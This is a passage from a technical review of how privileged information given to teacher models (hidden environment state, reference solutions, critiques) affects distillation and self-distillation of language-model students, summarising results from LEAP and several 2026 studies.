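That could be teaching, because the answer helps the teacher see which rule the student has misunderstood. It could also be partial leakage, which the audit's judge could easily miss. A teacher can lead the student to the answer without explaining any rule, for example by saying first that a word has the wrong ending and then that its vowel is wrong too. Researchers could tell the two apart by using the hidden-message test of Macina and colleagues with a new question about the same language.

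### Corrections from a teacher that sees the hidden state

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) studied agents that can only partly observe their environment. Its method, LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege), first trains the student on demonstrations and then repeats three steps.

1. The student attempts the training tasks and writes a reason and an action at each step.
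2. GPT-4o, which can see the privileged state, reads the failed attempts and writes better reasons and actions for the steps that need them.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student on all the corrections collected so far.

The student learns to write these corrections itself, so they have to make sense to a model that can't see the hidden state. The prompt therefore tells the teacher to use the privileged information without revealing it.

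In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the privileged information includes where objects are. In one training game, the student looks for two cell phones by opening drawers one after another. The teacher knows a phone is on a desk, but writes only that phones are often on desks and that looking there first would be more efficient. Before this training, a student looking for a watch searched shelf after shelf. Afterwards, it tried a side table and then a dresser, where it found the watch.

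The table shows the best results. WebShop is a simulated online shop that scores how well the purchase fits the request, and InterCode tests the use of Bash commands. The other figures are success rates.

| Environment | Privileged information | Student | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Object locations, best actions | Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop | Product details, an example product | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
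| InterCode | Correct command | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| InterCode | Correct command | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

In this comparison, GPT-4o lacked the privileged information it had when correcting the students, so they outperformed an uninformed version of their teacher. On InterCode, only the much larger student matched GPT-4o.

Access to the hidden state alone was not enough. Choudhury and Sodhi also trained a student on complete demonstrations by an informed teacher, under the same ban on revealing the hidden state. This student succeeded in only 42.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 91.0% after one round of corrections. It needed fewer actions when it succeeded, but the demonstrations had not taught it to recover from its mistakes.

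### How freely the teacher should use what it knows

Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts for the ALFWorld teacher, each allowing more use of the privileged state than the last. After one round of training, the student reached 73.1% with a teacher that used none of it, 91.0% with the middle prompt, and 5.2% with the prompt that allowed the most. The last student had started at 65.7%, so the corrections made it much worse.

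One game asks the student to put two kettles in a cabinet. The teacher that uses no privileged information sends the student to a cabinet, which is the wrong place to look. The middle teacher says kettles are likely to be on stove burners or countertops and sends the student to burner 4. The most permissive teacher sends the student to the same burner "as it contains the kettle."

The last two corrections recommend the same action and differ only in the reason. A student trained on the permissive version learns to state where an object is before it has looked, and presumably then acts on locations it has made up. The middle teacher's reason is also partly worked out backward from the answer, since nothing the student can see favors burner 4 over burner 1. This does little harm, because a student that finds one burner empty can try the next.

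Choudhury and Sodhi also prove a lower bound on the performance of the best student their procedure finds. In the notation used here, it is

J(π_S)/T ≥ J(π_T)/T − H(ε + γ),

where J is the total reward over T steps. The term ε is the realizability gap, the average distance between the teacher's choices given the hidden state and the best choices a student could make from the history alone. H is the most that one wrong action can cost, and γ shrinks over the rounds of training. More privileged information raises the teacher's reward J(π_T), but it also tends to raise ε.

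The room with four doors shows what happens when ε is large. Suppose the student has to pick a door immediately. The teacher gives the right door a probability of 1, while the student can do no better than give each door 1/4. The absolute differences between these probabilities add up to 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. With a prize worth 1, the bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it guarantees nothing.

The analysis suggests a compromise teacher that stays close to what it would do without the hidden state s. It gives each action a probability proportional to

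π_T(a | s) × π_T(a | h)^λ,

where a larger λ gives more weight to the uninformed choice. Suppose λ is 1 and the phone is on the desk. The informed teacher gives the desk 0.9 and the drawers 0.1, and the uninformed teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.27 and 0.07, so the compromise teacher gives the desk 0.79. If the phone were in the microwave, where the uninformed teacher would look only 2% of the time, the same calculation would give the microwave about 0.16. The compromise teacher passes on advice the student could have thought of and holds back most of what it could not. Choudhury and Sodhi had no access to GPT-4o's token probabilities, so they approximated this teacher with the prompt.

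### Solutions, answers and unrelated text in self-distillation

In distillation, developers can only choose what to put in the teacher's context. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher in OPSD a full solution, only the final answer, or a solved problem unrelated to the one the student was working on. They trained five models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of competition problems. Before this training, the models averaged 49.6%.

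| Teacher's context | Student attempts of up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| Unrelated solved problem | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| Answer alone | 45.9 | 44.6 |

The unrelated problem works as a placebo. It lengthens the teacher's prompt and shows what a finished solution looks like, and either could change the teacher's probabilities. If a student does as well with the placebo as with the real solution, then facts about the problem did not cause its improvement. The total effect of the solution splits into two parts:

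solution − untrained = (solution − unrelated) + (unrelated − untrained).

For short attempts, the full solution raised scores by 0.9 points and unrelated text lowered them by 0.7, so the relevant content added 1.6 points. For longer attempts, the full solution lowered scores by 1.0 points and unrelated text lowered them by 1.1, so the content added only 0.1 points. Since both contexts made the models slightly worse, this near-tie does not show that unrelated text can help. The full solution also stayed ahead on the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries, at 69.3% against 67.7%.

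It made little difference whether the answers shown to the teacher were correct. On problems with integer answers, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher saw the correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two sets of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9% whether the answers were right or wrong.

A larger change in the teacher's probabilities also did not mean better training. Before training, the average divergence between teacher and student was 0.016 with the answer alone, 0.054 with an unrelated problem and 0.108 with the full solution. The answer alone changed the teacher least but lowered accuracy most. Adding a long chain of reasoning to the solution raised the divergence to 0.179, but Qwen3-1.7B scored 30.8% with it, compared with 35.3% with the solution alone.

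### How much improvement needs no reference

Some of the gains that researchers credit to privileged information come from a different asymmetry. Qwen3 models can answer directly or think at length first, and in some OPSD experiments the student answers directly while the teacher is in thinking mode. In this setup, Li and colleagues found that the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models, tested in thinking mode, rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and to 55.4% when it had no privileged information.

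In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied the same arrangement in more detail. They prepared six references for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, ranging from the answer alone to a complete reasoning trace of almost 5,000 tokens. All six end with the same answer. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on new problems from the same collection after 100 training steps.

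| Teacher's reference | Gain over the untrained model (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
| Answer alone | 2.4 |
| Central idea | 2.2 |
| Key steps in order | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |
| Narrative summary | 2.5 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 2.4 |

Training without a reference produced more than half of the largest gain. The polished solution added another 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this difference was not significant after correction for the six comparisons. The result was clearer for SmolLM3-3B, where the complete trace added two points at step 50, although by step 100 every compared version of that model had fallen below its starting accuracy.

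Zhang and colleagues found that relevant text did better than a placebo, which Li and colleagues did not find for long attempts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution or the key steps with text of the same length from another problem, accuracy fell by about two points. Each comparison used a single training run, but the difference is close to the 1.6 points that Li and colleagues found for short attempts.

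The same reference can also help in one set-up and harm in another. When Zhang and colleagues trained the student on long attempts written in thinking mode, the gains at step 50 turned into losses for all three references they tried. The length of the attempts, the mode and the share of the text the teacher scored all changed together, so the cause is unclear.

The ranking of references also depends on how the student is tested. In thinking mode, the Qwen student whose teacher had the complete trace scored 0.6 points higher than the student trained without a reference. When both had to answer directly, it scored 10.8 points lower.

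These experiments also address the worry that an informed teacher trains students to stop writing words such as "wait". Every reference made such words less likely, whether training helped or harmed. When Zhang and colleagues excluded these words from the training loss, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. They ran this test only in the set-up where training had helped, so using these words less could still matter on longer attempts.

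### Critiques as context for the teacher

A reference solution shows how to solve the problem, but not where a student went wrong. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the self-teacher a critique that follows the student's attempt. A critic model copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Students trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher had the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than those trained with GRPO.

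Kara and Ersoy found that the reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, even at correct tokens, while the critique changed them only at the mistakes. In the running example, a teacher given the critique would keep the sums 1,683 and 950 and change only the end, where the student forgot to subtract 315. A reference that lists all the multiples and adds them up could make the teacher assign low probabilities to the student's tokens from the first line, even though the student's method was sound. SDPO's comment "Don't include n" has the same advantage as the critique.

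A weak critic without the correct answer will sometimes rewrite a step that was right, and a larger share of its objections will be mistaken as the student improves. Suppose the critic objects to 80% of wrong attempts and 20% of correct ones. Then 80% of its objections are justified when the student is right half the time, but only 31% are when the student is right 90% of the time. A verifier that sends the critic only wrong attempts would prevent objections to correct ones, though the critic could still blame the wrong step.

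Some results described earlier suggest that the teacher's context doesn't have to be correct. OASIS improved its students even though its teacher usually saw an unsuccessful attempt. However, it needs a verifier to choose the attempts it trains on. The self-teachers that saw wrong answers trained Qwen3-1.7B about as well as those that saw correct ones.

Neither result shows that a critic's mistakes are harmless. An answer on its own barely changes the teacher's probabilities, whereas a critique can help only by changing them at particular steps. A direct test would have the same critic write critiques with and without the reference answer, then train a student on each set. In the written-feedback experiment, the answer added little on tasks the teachers could already do fairly well. If distillation works the same way, a critic without ground truth may be good enough for problems it can mostly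 solve, but not for problems like those in Linguini.

### Conditions for a benefit

Privileged information may help when the teacher would be uncertain without it. The contrast between Linguini and Codeforces supports this. On ARC-AGI-1, the answer helped little even though the puzzles were hard, perhaps because the teachers already received an automatic report on the errors in the student's grid. In distillation, Zhang and colleagues found that the polished solution helped most on problems the untrained model had never solved when answering directly.

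Even where there is uncertainty to resolve, privileged information helps only if the teacher can turn it into a useful correction. Choudhury and Sodhi tested this by replacing GPT-4o with an informed copy of the student. On ALFWorld the student again reached 91.8%, but it took two rounds, whereas with GPT-4o it had reached a similar level after one. On WebShop its score rose only from 29.4 to 39.8, compared with 61.8 under GPT-4o. In ALFWorld, knowing an object's location almost determines the next action, but in WebShop a teacher with a list of product details must still work out when to go back and when to buy.

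A second condition is that the student could have reached the correction from the information it has. *One Symptom, Three Levers* takes this criterion from robotics. In one well-known method, a driving agent that has the exact layout of a scene teaches another that has only a camera. This works because the second agent can recover the layout from the image. The ALFWorld student that fell to 5.2% shows how much harm violating this condition can do.

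The condition is too strict, because a student can also learn a hidden rule that never changes, such as the unstated use of base nine in Zuin and colleagues' arithmetic problems. One of these problems has the answer 4 in ordinary arithmetic and 3 in base nine, and the student can't tell from the question which to give.

On tasks with such rules, accuracy typically improved about 8 points more when the informed teacher wrote the attempts than when the student did. This seems to contradict LEAP, where informed demonstrations did much worse than corrections. The results may differ because the students had to learn different things. The ALFWorld student needed practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but a student that always calculates in base ten rarely writes steps where base nine would be useful, so a teacher has less to correct.

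The condition also cannot explain why the answer, the key steps and the full solution do not work equally well as references in mathematics. A student could in principle derive all three from the question.

Privileged information may therefore need to include a method, not just a result, to help. The strongest support comes from a study by Yu and colleagues (2026), which *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes. On C-Eval, a test of general knowledge, students scored 63.0% when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5% when it had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had hints that named the steps without carrying them out. But the teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the result may not hold for self-distillation.

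The evidence from self-distillation is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher the key steps or the polished solution worked slightly better than giving it the answer alone, but giving it the complete trace, which also contains the method, did not. In written feedback, the full Omni-MATH solution was no more useful than the answer. A teacher may not need to see the method if it can reconstruct it from the answer.

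*One Symptom, Three Levers* combines the last two conditions in a ranking by risk, with the final answer as the riskiest, followed by worked solutions, full reasoning, plans and rubrics, and error reports as the safest. The review warns that this ranking has only partial support. Kaur and colleagues, whose results it summarizes, found that a full solution gave the largest gains when the student could write only short texts but did harm when it could write long ones, while the answer alone left the model close to its original accuracy. Li and colleagues also found the full solution less helpful for longer attempts, but in their study the answer alone was the most harmful of the three contexts at both lengths.
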